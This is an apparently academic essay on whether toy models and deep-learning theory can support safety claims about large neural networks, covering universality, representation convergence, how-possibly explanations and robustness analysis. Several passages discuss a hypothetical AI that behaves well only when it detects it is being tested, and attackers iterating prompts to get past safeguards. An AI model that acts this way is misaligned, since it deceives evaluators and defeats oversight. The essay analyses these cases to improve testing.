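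*Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* turns this into a rule that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system if both are in the same universality class. Rice (2025) defends the rule even for real systems whose causes and mechanisms differ from the model's. Universality is therefore a poor basis for claims about mechanism. Particles in the lattice gas turn by 60 degrees when they collide, but water molecules do not, so an instrument designed to count such turns would be useless in a water pipe. Likewise, if a toy model and a language model shared a universality class, that alone would give engineers no reason to expect a monitor built around the toy model's inner workings to detect anything in the language model.

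### Networks before training

The clearest universality classes for neural networks come from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), a textbook by the physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, based on research with the mathematician Boris Hanin. They classify networks by their activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Engineers start training from random weights, and in a deep network a signal may pass through a hundred layers of them. Let K be the average square of the weighted sums in one layer. In a very wide network whose random weights have variance C divided by the width, and with no constants added to the sums, the value in the next layer is

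K′ = C ⟨σ(z)²⟩,

where σ is the activation function and the average is over Gaussian random numbers z with variance K. Each layer repeats the same step, much as each round of coarse-graining does in a magnet, so K can have fixed points too.

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This halves the average square, so K′ = (C/2)K. If C is 2, the signal keeps its size at any depth. If C is 1.9, K falls to 0.6 per cent of its starting value after 100 layers, and if C is 2.1, it grows about 130-fold. Like a magnet's temperature, C has a critical value, which engineers must set quite precisely. At criticality, neither the signal nor small differences between two inputs grow or shrink exponentially with depth.

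Roberts, Yaida and Hanin define the classes by what happens to signals at this critical setting. ReLU and other functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero belong to a scale-invariant class, where K stays constant. The S-shaped function tanh has a critical C of 1. For small K, each layer then gives K′ ≈ K − 2K², so after ℓ layers K is roughly 1/(2ℓ), or about 0.005 after 100 layers. The sine function is in the same class as tanh. Its K falls as 1/ℓ, which has the same power but a different constant, just as for magnets with different grids. Some smoother functions, such as GELU, which many language models have used, form half-stable classes. With suitable random constants added to the sums, they have a fixed point above zero that attracts K from one side and repels it from the other. The logistic sigmoid, another S-shaped curve, has no critical setting.

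These are universality classes in much the same sense as in physics, with a rule applied repeatedly, fixed points, and details that demonstrably don't affect how the signal scales. But they describe very wide networks at initialization, before training. They help engineers choose starting weights that make a deep network trainable, but not decide whether to release it, because two networks that start out identical can learn to translate poetry or to write malware, depending on the data.

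### Do trained networks end up alike?

The evidence for universality in trained networks is experimental. Simon and colleagues report that image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. They also note that the two main designs for image recognition perform about equally well once researchers match their data, computing power and training methods.

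In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes internally for an input, which researchers can treat as a point in space. In one test, researchers give an image network 1,024 pictures and a language network their captions. For each item, they list its ten nearest neighbours in each network's space and count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would share about one per cent of these neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more closely with image networks, both on this measure and on others that compare the overall arrangement of the points.

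The choice of measure matters a great deal. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two biases that make larger networks look more alike. On measures of overall arrangement, even unrelated representations get a positive score, which grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples, so wider networks score higher. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data could reach.

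They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall arrangement and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still some evidence for global convergence, though much weaker than before the correction.

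*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to millions. With a small, fixed number of neighbours, agreement between image and language networks dropped, while agreement between networks of the same kind held steady. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this drop to the finer scale of the comparison. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest one per cent, but ten among a million are the nearest thousandth of one per cent. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to one per cent of the collection, agreement stayed stable. Image and language networks may therefore agree that photographs of dogs belong together without agreeing on which two dogs are most alike.

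*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading, because the local measure compared the identities of neighbours and the global ones compared numerical values. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each network, then counts the links that two networks share. After correction, this overlap also tended to rise with ability. The paper then scores each shared link as e^(−|ln(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ sets the tolerance. The trend flattened as τ fell. With τ = 1, lengths that differ by 10 per cent still score 0.91, but with τ = 0.01 they score less than 0.0001. Failing such a strict test is little evidence against rougher agreement. But universality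 in physics is a claim about numerical values, and the best measurements of β in fluids come within about one per cent of the Ising value.

None of this yet shows that neural networks form a universality class. Nobody has identified a coarse-graining rule that carries different trained networks to a common fixed point, and there are no critical exponents to compare. Simon and colleagues list as open problems what such classes would be and how wide a range of networks converge on similar representations. Theorists have derived convergence for some simple cases, including deep linear networks, but the derivations are specific to those networks. Franklin finds the same limitation in real-space renormalization.

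Simon and colleagues also suggest an analogy with convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems evolve similar solutions. This may be the better analogy for now. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because both swim fast, but their similar shape doesn't mean that dolphins have gills. Similar representations are equally weak evidence that two networks will share a dangerous behaviour, particularly a rare one. If two networks had no neighbours in common for one item out of 1,024 but agreed perfectly on the rest, their similarity score would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

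### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues count these shared behaviours as one of five signs that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. The others are solvable cases, useful limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, and a growing understanding of the settings engineers choose for training. They call the theory learning mechanics and expect it to predict aggregate quantities, such as the average loss, from a basic description of the network, the data and the training process.

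One of its practical successes concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Under standard settings, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, so engineers must search for it again at each size. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now tune a small network and use the same rate for a large one, even though, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths. This decision suits using a small model in place of a large one, because if the rate is wrong, the developer will see it in the loss during training and will have wasted some computing time.

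Simon and colleagues hope the theory will help safety by identifying the variables that matter in large models, which would make oversight and control easier. They also want it to support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Researchers in that field often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space and that only a few concepts are active at once. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. One objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, and their reply is partly that human overseers would still need a theory they can follow.

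Another objection is that safety depends on a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and training steps is too fine-grained to capture. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they place their own theory furthest from psychology. They think all three levels are necessary and that interpretability can connect the other two. That is a reasonable research plan, but release decisions mostly concern a model's capabilities and goals, so the theory can inform them only once those connections exist.

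Simon and colleagues also have a good reason to prefer average-case predictions to worst-case bounds. Neural networks perform much better than classical learning theory guarantees, so its bounds revealed little about how actual networks behave. An accurate average is more informative for most scientific purposes. They expect their theory to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept this to get a simple picture elsewhere. They mean unusual learning systems, but inputs can be handcrafted too, for example by an attacker who tries thousands of prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards.

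## How-possibly explanations and what a mere possibility justifies

Modellers rarely show that the details a toy model of a neural network omits make no difference. Without showing this, they can still offer a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could happen without establishing that it does happen that way. A how-actually explanation gives the real reason. If a kitchen floods while its owner is away, "a pipe may have burst" is a how-possibly explanation, and the plumber who finds the hole can give the how-actually explanation. Philosophers disagree about what a how-possibly explanation requires, and some doubt that a very unrealistic model can provide one.

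### Segregation on a checkerboard

The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation. *Simple models and understanding in science* (Malik, 2021) describes the original version, which used coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin stand for households from two groups, and they start in random positions with some squares left empty. A household is content if at least a third of its neighbours on the surrounding squares belong to its own group. Otherwise, it moves to an empty square where they do. A household with eight neighbours would be content with five from the other group. Yet after fairly few moves, the board separates into large blocks of each kind.

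In a random half-and-half arrangement, about one in seven households with eight neighbours has fewer than three from its own group. When such a household leaves, its former neighbours from the same group each lose a neighbour like themselves, and some become discontented too. The household that left then settles where its own group is well represented, which makes that area more uniform.

The same mild preferences that can produce segregation are also compatible with complete integration. If the two kinds of coin alternate like the colours of the board, a household in the middle has four neighbours of its own kind out of eight, one at the edge has two out of five, and one in a corner has one out of three, so nobody wants to move.

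Schelling's result was surprising because many people had thought that only strong prejudice could divide a city this way. But it doesn't show that mild preferences divided any actual city. In surveys of American cities, many residents wanted their own group to be the majority, a much stronger preference than the one in Schelling's model, and some researchers attribute most of the segregation to housing discrimination. These cities would probably be segregated even if nobody had the mild preferences in the model.

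### What makes an explanation only possible?

The philosopher William Dray introduced how-possibly explanations in 1957, in response to Carl Hempel's view that to explain an event is to show why it had to happen. Dray argued that people sometimes want an explanation because an event seemed impossible. The explanation then only has to "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened" (quoted in Pearson 2018, *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*). For Dray, it is complete once it removes the reason for doubt. Verreault-Julien (2019) points out in *Understanding With Models* that Schelling's model doesn't quite fit this description, because people accepted that segregation could happen and doubted only that mild preferences could cause it. Dray also required the explanation to give a condition that actually held and was necessary for the event, and the model gives neither an actual condition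 nor a necessary one.

Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, proposed in 1990 that a how-possibly explanation is one that still lacks some of its evidence. To explain a trait fully as an adaptation, he thought, a biologist needs evidence of five things: that natural selection acted on the trait, why the environment favoured it, that it is heritable, how the population was structured, and which form of the trait came first. A biologist with evidence of only two or three has explained how the trait possibly arose. On this view, how-possibly explanations differ from full ones only in how much of the evidence is in hand, which describes a lot of unfinished research well. But a how-possibly explanation can remain correct even after evidence shows that something else was the actual cause. If sociologists proved that discrimination alone had segregated Chicago, Schelling would still be right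 that mild preferences can segregate a city.

Patrick Forber defended a version of Dray's position in 2010. He distinguishes global how-possibly explanations, which use an abstract model to show that an outcome is consistent with certain general assumptions, from local ones, which combine known processes with guesses about the history of a particular case. Schelling's board would be global, and a version that started from a conjectured map of Chicago in 1900 would be local. Forber considers the global kind complete, because its only purpose is to show consistency. However, Verreault-Julien reports that Alisa Bokulich, in her 2014 study of tiger bush, the striped vegetation of some dry regions, found that the two kinds can mix, and that a highly idealized model may be closer to the actual explanation than one with more causal detail. For example, ecologists might be confident that plants help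 their close neighbours and compete for water with those further away, but not know whether this happens through roots or surface runoff.

Pearson suggests that a how-possibly explanation can also be complete because it answers the different question of whether a type of explanation suits a subject at all. Pearson's example is the nineteenth-century biologist Wilhelm His, who built rudimentary physical models of how animals develop. Much research on toy physics models of neural networks seems to have a similar aim. Its success would be a reason to fund more such research, but not to release a particular system.

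Verreault-Julien reduces these accounts to a common form. A how-actually explanation states that p because q, and a how-possibly explanation states that it is possible that p because q. A researcher can have good evidence for the second statement and none for the first, but has to specify the kind of possibility. The laws of nature allow a solid gold sphere a kilometre across, even if none exists, but not a uranium sphere of that size, because a chain reaction would start long before it was finished. Both spheres are logically possible, but logic alone excludes very little. Verreault-Julien compares explanations that are possible only in this weak sense to Rudyard Kipling's story in which the camel got its hump from saying "Humph!" too often.

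### Models with and without a theory behind them

Reutlinger and colleagues distinguish embedded toy models, which apply a well-confirmed theory to a simplified case, from autonomous toy models, which have no such theory behind them. Their example of an embedded model is a solar system with only the Sun and one planet. Newton's laws give this planet an elliptical orbit, which is roughly right for the Earth. The model ignores Jupiter, but astronomers can use the same laws to calculate what difference Jupiter makes. Its pull on the Earth is always less than a ten-thousandth of the Sun's.

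Reutlinger and colleagues argue that an embedded toy model can give a how-actually explanation if the theory justifies the idealizations in a way that leaves the explanation at least approximately true. Modellers can use the theory to restore what they left out, as with Jupiter, or to show that the omission makes no difference, as in a minimal-model explanation. They can also treat the model as describing a tendency and use the theory to work out how that tendency combines with other influences. None of these methods works readily for Schelling's model. Nobody has shown that income is irrelevant to segregation, and no established law describes how mild preferences combine with discrimination. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some autonomous models, but not necessarily all, are best understood as giving only how-possibly explanations.

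A model isn't embedded just because its equations come from physics. In 2000 Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko modelled an economy as a gas, in which people exchange money when they meet, much as molecules exchange energy when they collide. The model reproduces the general shape of income distributions in many countries. But statistical mechanics is well confirmed for molecules, not for people, who sometimes trade in groups and have expectations about the future, so Reutlinger and colleagues count the model as autonomous. A model that treats parts of a neural network as magnets is also autonomous until someone shows that those parts obey the equations for magnets.

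Neural networks are unusual because engineers wrote the training rules and know them exactly. Saxe and colleagues applied a real training rule to their linear network, and anyone can put the nonlinear function back and train the resulting network. But researchers cannot calculate beforehand how much each omission matters, whereas astronomers can do so for Jupiter. The linear network is therefore close to being embedded when the target is another small network on a simple task. It is closer to being autonomous when the target is a large language model, whose training data nobody can describe mathematically.

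### Can an unrealistic model show a real possibility?

The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2000 that we learn from Schelling's model because it is credible, meaning that we accept that its cities could be real, much as we accept the world of a realistic novel. Till Grüne-Yanoff developed this idea, arguing that a credible model can justifiably change our confidence that something is impossible or necessary. For example, before Schelling, one might have believed that segregation must result from racist preferences, and his model gives a reason to doubt that.

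In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling objects that credible stories can describe impossible worlds. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen. The story is coherent, though seeing the future in this way may well be impossible. She also cites an early twentieth-century story about a machine that disturbs the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. Readers who didn't know that physicists had given up on the ether would have had no reason to find the story incredible. Credibility is therefore a guide to possibility only for people with the right background knowledge, and she argues that nobody has specified what that knowledge is for models like Schelling's. The laws of physics are not enough, because nobody thought they ruled out his result, and sociology has few laws of its own.

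Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, is more sceptical still. He uses "minimal model" in Grüne-Yanoff's sense, which is much stricter than Batterman and Rice's. Such a model resembles nothing real, is not constrained by natural laws and isolates no real causes. Fumagalli finds that its defenders give no good account of which property could teach us anything about the world. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), he concludes that modellers have to add information about the target. For Schelling's model, this would include the facts that people care who their neighbours are and sometimes move house because of it. Fumagalli says that if defenders relax the definition to allow some resemblance, their claim becomes trivial.

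Grüne-Yanoff had already defended such models in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013), before Fumagalli's two articles, by pointing to what they do in practice. He distinguishes five types of learning from models of merely possible processes, conditions and results. One of his examples is George Ainslie's model of self-control, in which people who greatly overvalue immediate rewards can still be only moderately impulsive, because they treat each choice as a prediction of their later ones. He and Sjölin Wirling later argued that much of the disagreement comes from confusing what is possible for all we know with what the world itself allows. Fumagalli replies in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results* that, even with this distinction, models with no link to the world cannot by themselves justify claims about what the world allows, though he accepts that highly idealized models of other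 kinds may do so.

Verreault-Julien replies that a model does not itself have to be possible. Physicists model water both as separate particles and as a continuous substance, and it can't be both. He treats a model's results as evidence for a claim about the world, to be combined with whatever else we know. He allows that this evidence may get weaker as the assumptions get less realistic. In practice his position is close to Fumagalli's, since both require knowledge from outside the model.

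AI researchers have an advantage here over economists, because a trained toy network is a real neural network, whereas Schelling's board only represents a city. If the toy network behaves in a certain way, then at least one network trained by that method can behave that way, and nobody has to judge whether the model is credible. Showing that a large language model can do the same takes further evidence.

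### Why warnings are easier to support than assurances

A warning says that harm can occur. An assurance says that it will not, or only with a stated low probability. Toy models support the two very unequally, for the following reasons:

1. An assurance often relies on a general principle, for example that a network whose performance has stayed flat for a long time will not suddenly improve while its data and training settings stay the same.
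2. Such a principle covers every system that meets its conditions, so a single real exception refutes it.
3. A toy model can be that exception if it meets the conditions and if its behaviour is possible in the sense that the principle denies.
4. A toy model without the harmful behaviour shows only that some systems are harmless, which is compatible with harm in the target.
5. More harmless toy models only add to the list of harmless systems, unless someone shows that their differences from the target don't matter.

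One real possibility is therefore enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen, but harmless toy models, however many there are, are not enough to establish that it will not happen. The linear network's long plateaus and sudden improvements refute the principle in the first step, but they do not imply that any particular language model will suddenly improve.

A thousand harmless toy models would be evidence that a target system is harmless if they were a random sample of systems like it. They would then give 95 per cent confidence that at most about three such systems in a thousand are harmful. But researchers choose toy models because they can solve them, and whatever makes a model solvable may also make it harmless. For example, iron is magnetic, but Ising's chain, a toy model of a magnet, has no magnetic phase at any length or with any strength of coupling between neighbours.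 Varying the length and coupling therefore gives infinitely many models without magnetism.

Assurances are possible where a theory covers the target. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, whatever its design, so engineers don't need to count earlier failures to be certain that the next perpetual motion machine will fail. Verreault-Julien considers models that show why something is impossible as valuable as those that show a possibility. But no comparable theory restricts what large neural networks may do with arbitrary input.

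The third step is the most open to abuse, because a model may show the wrong kind of possibility. Suppose a theorist defines an imaginary AI system that always detects whether it is being tested, behaves well if it is and causes harm if it isn't. This shows that a perfect test record is logically compatible with later harm, and so refutes the claim that passing every test proves a system safe. But it is no evidence against the claim that training never produces such systems, because the theorist stipulated the behaviour. Sjölin Wirling gives the example of faster-than-light travel. Showing that it is possible in some very broad sense does not rebut the claim that the laws of physics forbid it for anything with mass.

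A researcher can answer the claim about training only by training a network and finding the behaviour in it. If the network is small, a sceptic can still say that large ones are different, and only evidence about large networks can settle that. The strength of a warning therefore depends on the kind of possibility that supports it. A merely conceptual possibility may justify spending an afternoon designing a test. A behaviour that has appeared in a trained network, even a small one, is a good reason to run the test on the system a developer plans to release.

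### Acting on possibilities without probabilities

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for decades. Their models are far more detailed than toy models, but all contain idealizations, and they disagree. If eight out of ten models predict a drier summer, the chance of a drier summer is not necessarily 80 per cent, because the models are not a random sample and often share the same errors. In *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (2009), the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed that scientists treat climate projections as possibilistic, meaning as statements about what may happen, without probabilities.

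Betz contrasts two rules for deciding which scenarios policymakers should consider. Under modal inductivism, scientists include a scenario only after someone has shown that it is possible. Under modal falsificationism, they include any scenario that someone has worked out, until someone shows that it conflicts with what is known. Betz argues for the second rule because the first treats ignorance about a danger as evidence of safety.

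Projections of sea level show how much the choice matters. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out rapid changes in ice sheet flow, which scientists did not understand well enough to model. Someone who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have been following the first rule, perhaps unknowingly. Two years later, British scientists published an additional scenario for contingency planning, with a rise of 93 centimetres to 1.9 metres by 2100. They thought the upper end very unlikely but gave it no numerical probability. The scenario was still useful because an engineer could check whether a planned flood barrier would survive such a rise, or could at least be made higher later.

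In *Are climate models credible worlds?* (2015), Betz asks why a model's results should count as serious possibilities if its assumptions are false, a difficulty Sjölin Wirling later raised about toy models. He answers with a weaker notion of a credible world that tolerates some false assumptions, and he presents it as a way to defend common scientific practice, not as a settled result.

AI developers could use Betz's second rule to keep a list of possible failures. They could add a failure because a toy model shows it, but removing one would require knowledge about the system itself, such as a proof that it lacks access to something the failure requires. A toy model that doesn't show the failure would not be enough. The list would probably grow quickly, since people can invent failures faster than anyone can exclude them, and few of these would conflict with the little that is known about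 large networks. Even a long list can justify a precaution that helps against many of the failures on it, such as keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release. But if two precautions guard against different failures and a developer can take only one, the list alone gives no reason to prefer either.

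## Testing whether a result depends on an unrealistic assumption

A failure in a toy model may come from one of the model's unrealistic assumptions and have nothing to do with the real system. Researchers can check this through robustness analysis, which means changing the assumption and seeing whether the result still holds. Modellers rely on this method most where they have no established theory for judging how much each idealization matters, as in ecology, economics and the study of large neural networks. Several well-known claims about neural networks proved narrower than they first seemed once researchers varied the assumptions.

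### Predators, prey and pesticide

The population biologist Richard Levins described the method in 1966. He advised biologists to study a problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a central assumption. If the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements in 1981. He considered a result robust if it stays the same under several derivations that are at least partly independent.

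Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the method with a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP.

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply when nothing eats them, m is the death rate of predators, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators each catch supports. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Over a full cycle, the number of predators averages r/a and the number of prey averages m/(ab).

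Suppose a pesticide kills both predators and prey, so that r falls by 20 per cent and m rises by 40 per cent. On average, predators then become 20 per cent rarer, but prey become 40 per cent more common. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle. Fishing has the same effect, and Volterra used this to explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when people fished less.

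The model assumes that prey would multiply forever without predators. To remove this assumption, ecologists replace rV with rV(1 − V/K), where K is the largest number of prey the habitat can support. Both populations then settle at constant values instead of cycling endlessly. But the number of prey is still m/(ab), and the number of predators, now (r/a)(1 − m/(abK)), still falls when r falls or m rises. The principle also still holds after a further change that limits how much each predator can eat. The original model was therefore reliable about the effect of pesticide but not about the cycles, and nobody could have known this from the original equations alone.

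*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes three versions of the method. Parameter analysis changes only numbers, such as the size of the board in Schelling's model of segregation. Structural analysis removes or replaces an assumption, as with the limit on prey. Representational analysis changes the whole mathematical framework. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman did this by simulating individual predators and prey instead of using equations for whole populations, and found the Volterra principle again. Houkes and colleagues say such successes are rare, and they think the main use of representational analysis may be to expose hidden assumptions when a result fails to reappear.

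### Can agreement among false models be evidence?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that robustness is much weaker evidence than Levins thought. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever all of them imply is also true. But modellers turn to robustness analysis because all their models are false, and in that case agreement between the models proves nothing. It also proves nothing if we don't know whether any of them is true.

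They also doubted that the models could be independent in any useful sense. Rival models of the same thing contradict each other, so they are not logically independent. In practice they also share many assumptions, which may be why they agree. Wimsatt had already warned of such "illusory robustness". Ising's chain is an example, because its lack of magnetism holds for any length or coupling but depends on the chain being one-dimensional.

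Levins (1993) answered in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that a partly false model is also partly true, and that the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. Let C be the core that all the models share, V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that differ, and R the result. If each V, combined with C, implies R, then C implies R whenever at least one V is true. If the Vs cover every possibility, C alone implies R. In practice the Vs never cover every possibility, so biologists can conclude only that C usually implies R, which Levins thought was unexciting as mathematics but could be good biology. Observation still has to support C itself.

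Weisberg similarly says that robustness analysis yields a conditional statement: if a certain structure is present and nothing else interferes, the result will follow. For the Volterra principle, the structure is that prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and the predator death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Robustness analysis only finds this statement; our confidence in it comes from past success in using this kind of mathematics to describe such populations. To apply it to a real lake, an ecologist also needs reason to think that the lake has this structure and that nothing there overrides it. For neural networks, there is little doubt about the mathematics, because engineers wrote the training rules. Most of the work is in showing that a particular large network has the structure.

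The debate continues. McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) argue that existing defences of robustness analysis treat a derivation as new evidence, although it is a logical truth that an ideal reasoner would already have known. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modellers are not ideal reasoners. When they derive a result without an assumption they had thought necessary, they reasonably become more confident that the remaining assumptions produce it. He accepts that the gain may be small, and that it supports claims about the world only if there is separate evidence for some of the assumptions or results. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that another recent defence, which treats robustness analysis as a way to rule out rival explanations, works as well for models as for experiments.

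Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that agreement among models does not confirm anything about the world without empirical support. Disagreement is often more informative. Lehtinen gives the example of climate researchers, who run their models without the added carbon dioxide. These runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C, which is a good reason to think that carbon dioxide causes the warming in the models. A safety researcher can use a toy model similarly, by removing the suspected cause of a failure and checking whether the failure goes away.

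### What infinity leaves out

Many toy models assume that something is infinite, and nobody can vary such an assumption in the ordinary way. Physicists often assume infinitely many particles, and neural network theorists often assume infinitely many neurons per layer. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, argues that such assumptions can mean two different things. One is an approximation, which describes a real system inexactly, for example by saying that a stone dropped through air has speed gt after a short time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The other is a description of a substitute system, such as a stone falling in a vacuum, for which the formula is exact. A limit system is a substitute in which some quantity is actually infinite.

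The limit of a property can differ from the property of the limiting system, as Norton shows with simple geometry. A sphere of radius 1 can be stretched into a capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinite cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good substitute for a long capsule. The same sphere can instead be stretched into an ellipsoid, which tapers towards its ends. It too becomes an infinite cylinder in the limit, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.356. An ellipsoid a hundred times as long as it is wide matches that value to three decimal places. Anyone who used the infinite cylinder to study long ellipsoids would therefore get a ratio about 15 per cent too low, and studying even longer ellipsoids would not remove the error.

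Sometimes no limit system exists. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume falls towards zero as the sphere grows, but there is no infinite sphere, because all the points on its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre. In other cases the limit system exists but behaves absurdly. For example, an infinite row of masses joined by springs can start moving without any cause, which violates the conservation of energy, although every finite row conserves energy.

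Norton concludes that physicists should be content with approximations where they can, and he argues that renormalization needs nothing more. Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, agrees that renormalization can do without infinite systems but thinks Norton dismisses them too quickly elsewhere. Every infinite system differs from finite ones at least in being infinite, which is usually harmless. For Wu, a difference matters only if it concerns a property the explanation relies on. This seems right, and it means modellers can test any infinite model by checking whether the property they need also belongs to large finite systems that grow the way real ones do.

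### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

For neural networks, the answer depends on a choice that looks like bookkeeping. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and the output

f(x) = n^(−b) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢx),

where σ is the activation function, wᵢ and aᵢ are the weights into and out of neuron i, and the factor n^(−b) keeps the sum from growing with the width. Suppose that the learning rate is proportional to n^c. The effect of one training step on the weights wᵢ then follows from a short calculation:

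1. The output depends on each wᵢ only through a term multiplied by n^(−b), so the gradient for wᵢ is proportional to n^(−b), and the step changes wᵢ by an amount proportional to n^(c−b).
2. Each such change shifts the output by an amount proportional to n^(c−2b). All n neurons push the output in the same direction, so the total shift is proportional to n^(c+1−2b).
3. If wide and narrow networks are to learn at the same pace, this shift must not depend on n, which requires c = 2b − 1.
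4. Each wᵢ then changes by an amount proportional to n^(b−1).

The obvious choice for b is 1/2, because a sum of n random numbers grows as the square root of n. The learning rate then stays the same at every width, and each weight moves by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Each weight in a network with 10,000 hidden neurons therefore moves a tenth as far as in a network with 100. As the width goes to infinity, each weight's movement shrinks to zero, but the output still changes because the effects of all these small movements add up.

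The features of such a network, meaning the input patterns that its hidden neurons respond to, therefore stay as random as they were at the start. Theorists like this limit because they can solve it. The neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another, stays constant during training, so learning reduces to a form of linear regression. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can then accurately predict a network's average error on new data. But they note that the limit often greatly overstates how much data ordinary networks need, because those networks do learn features.

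With b = 1, the learning rate must grow in proportion to n, and the movement of each weight no longer depends on the width. Any larger b would make the movement grow without bound, so b = 1 moves the weights as much as possible while keeping their movement bounded. The general form of this choice for deep networks is called the maximal-update parametrization. In this limit, hidden neurons specialize in the features that matter for the task.

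The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns a function built from three features. When the experimenters multiplied the network's output by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and lined up with the three features. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly changed, although the loss still fell.

Whether a theorem about "infinitely wide networks" is true may therefore depend on how the networks are scaled as their width grows. Suppose somebody used the tangent-kernel limit to argue that a very wide network cannot develop an internal feature that detects whether it is being tested. The conclusion would follow, but only because the choice of b rules out any new features. A developer who trains with the other scaling could not rely on that conclusion.

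Many theorists hold what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model with a finite grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. If it is true, real networks resemble Norton's capsules rather than his ellipsoids, but theorists still have to find the right limit, and they have not settled on one for depth. Very deep networks approach one limit if each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/depth and another if it shrinks as 1/√depth, and the two limits give noticeably different solutions in realistic designs.

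### Tuning a large network on a small one

The maximal-update limit has held up in a demanding practical test. Most language models train with Adam, which rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. A neuron in a deep hidden layer sums n inputs, and the changes to its n weights mostly reinforce each other, so its sum shifts by about n times the learning rate. To keep this shift the same at all widths, engineers divide the hidden layers' learning rate by n. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives this rule. Dividing by n^(3/2) instead would bring back frozen features. Without any division, the shifts grow with width, so the best learning rate depends on the size of the network.

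In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used them to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, so the numerical values found on the small model worked well on one more than 160 times larger. The tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run.

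Proof came later and covers much less. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width grows, but only for deep linear networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that this proof also keeps the first and last layers fixed, and calls a general proof an open question. Approximate calculations suggest that nonlinear networks behave similarly, although small effects of finite width can build up during long training.

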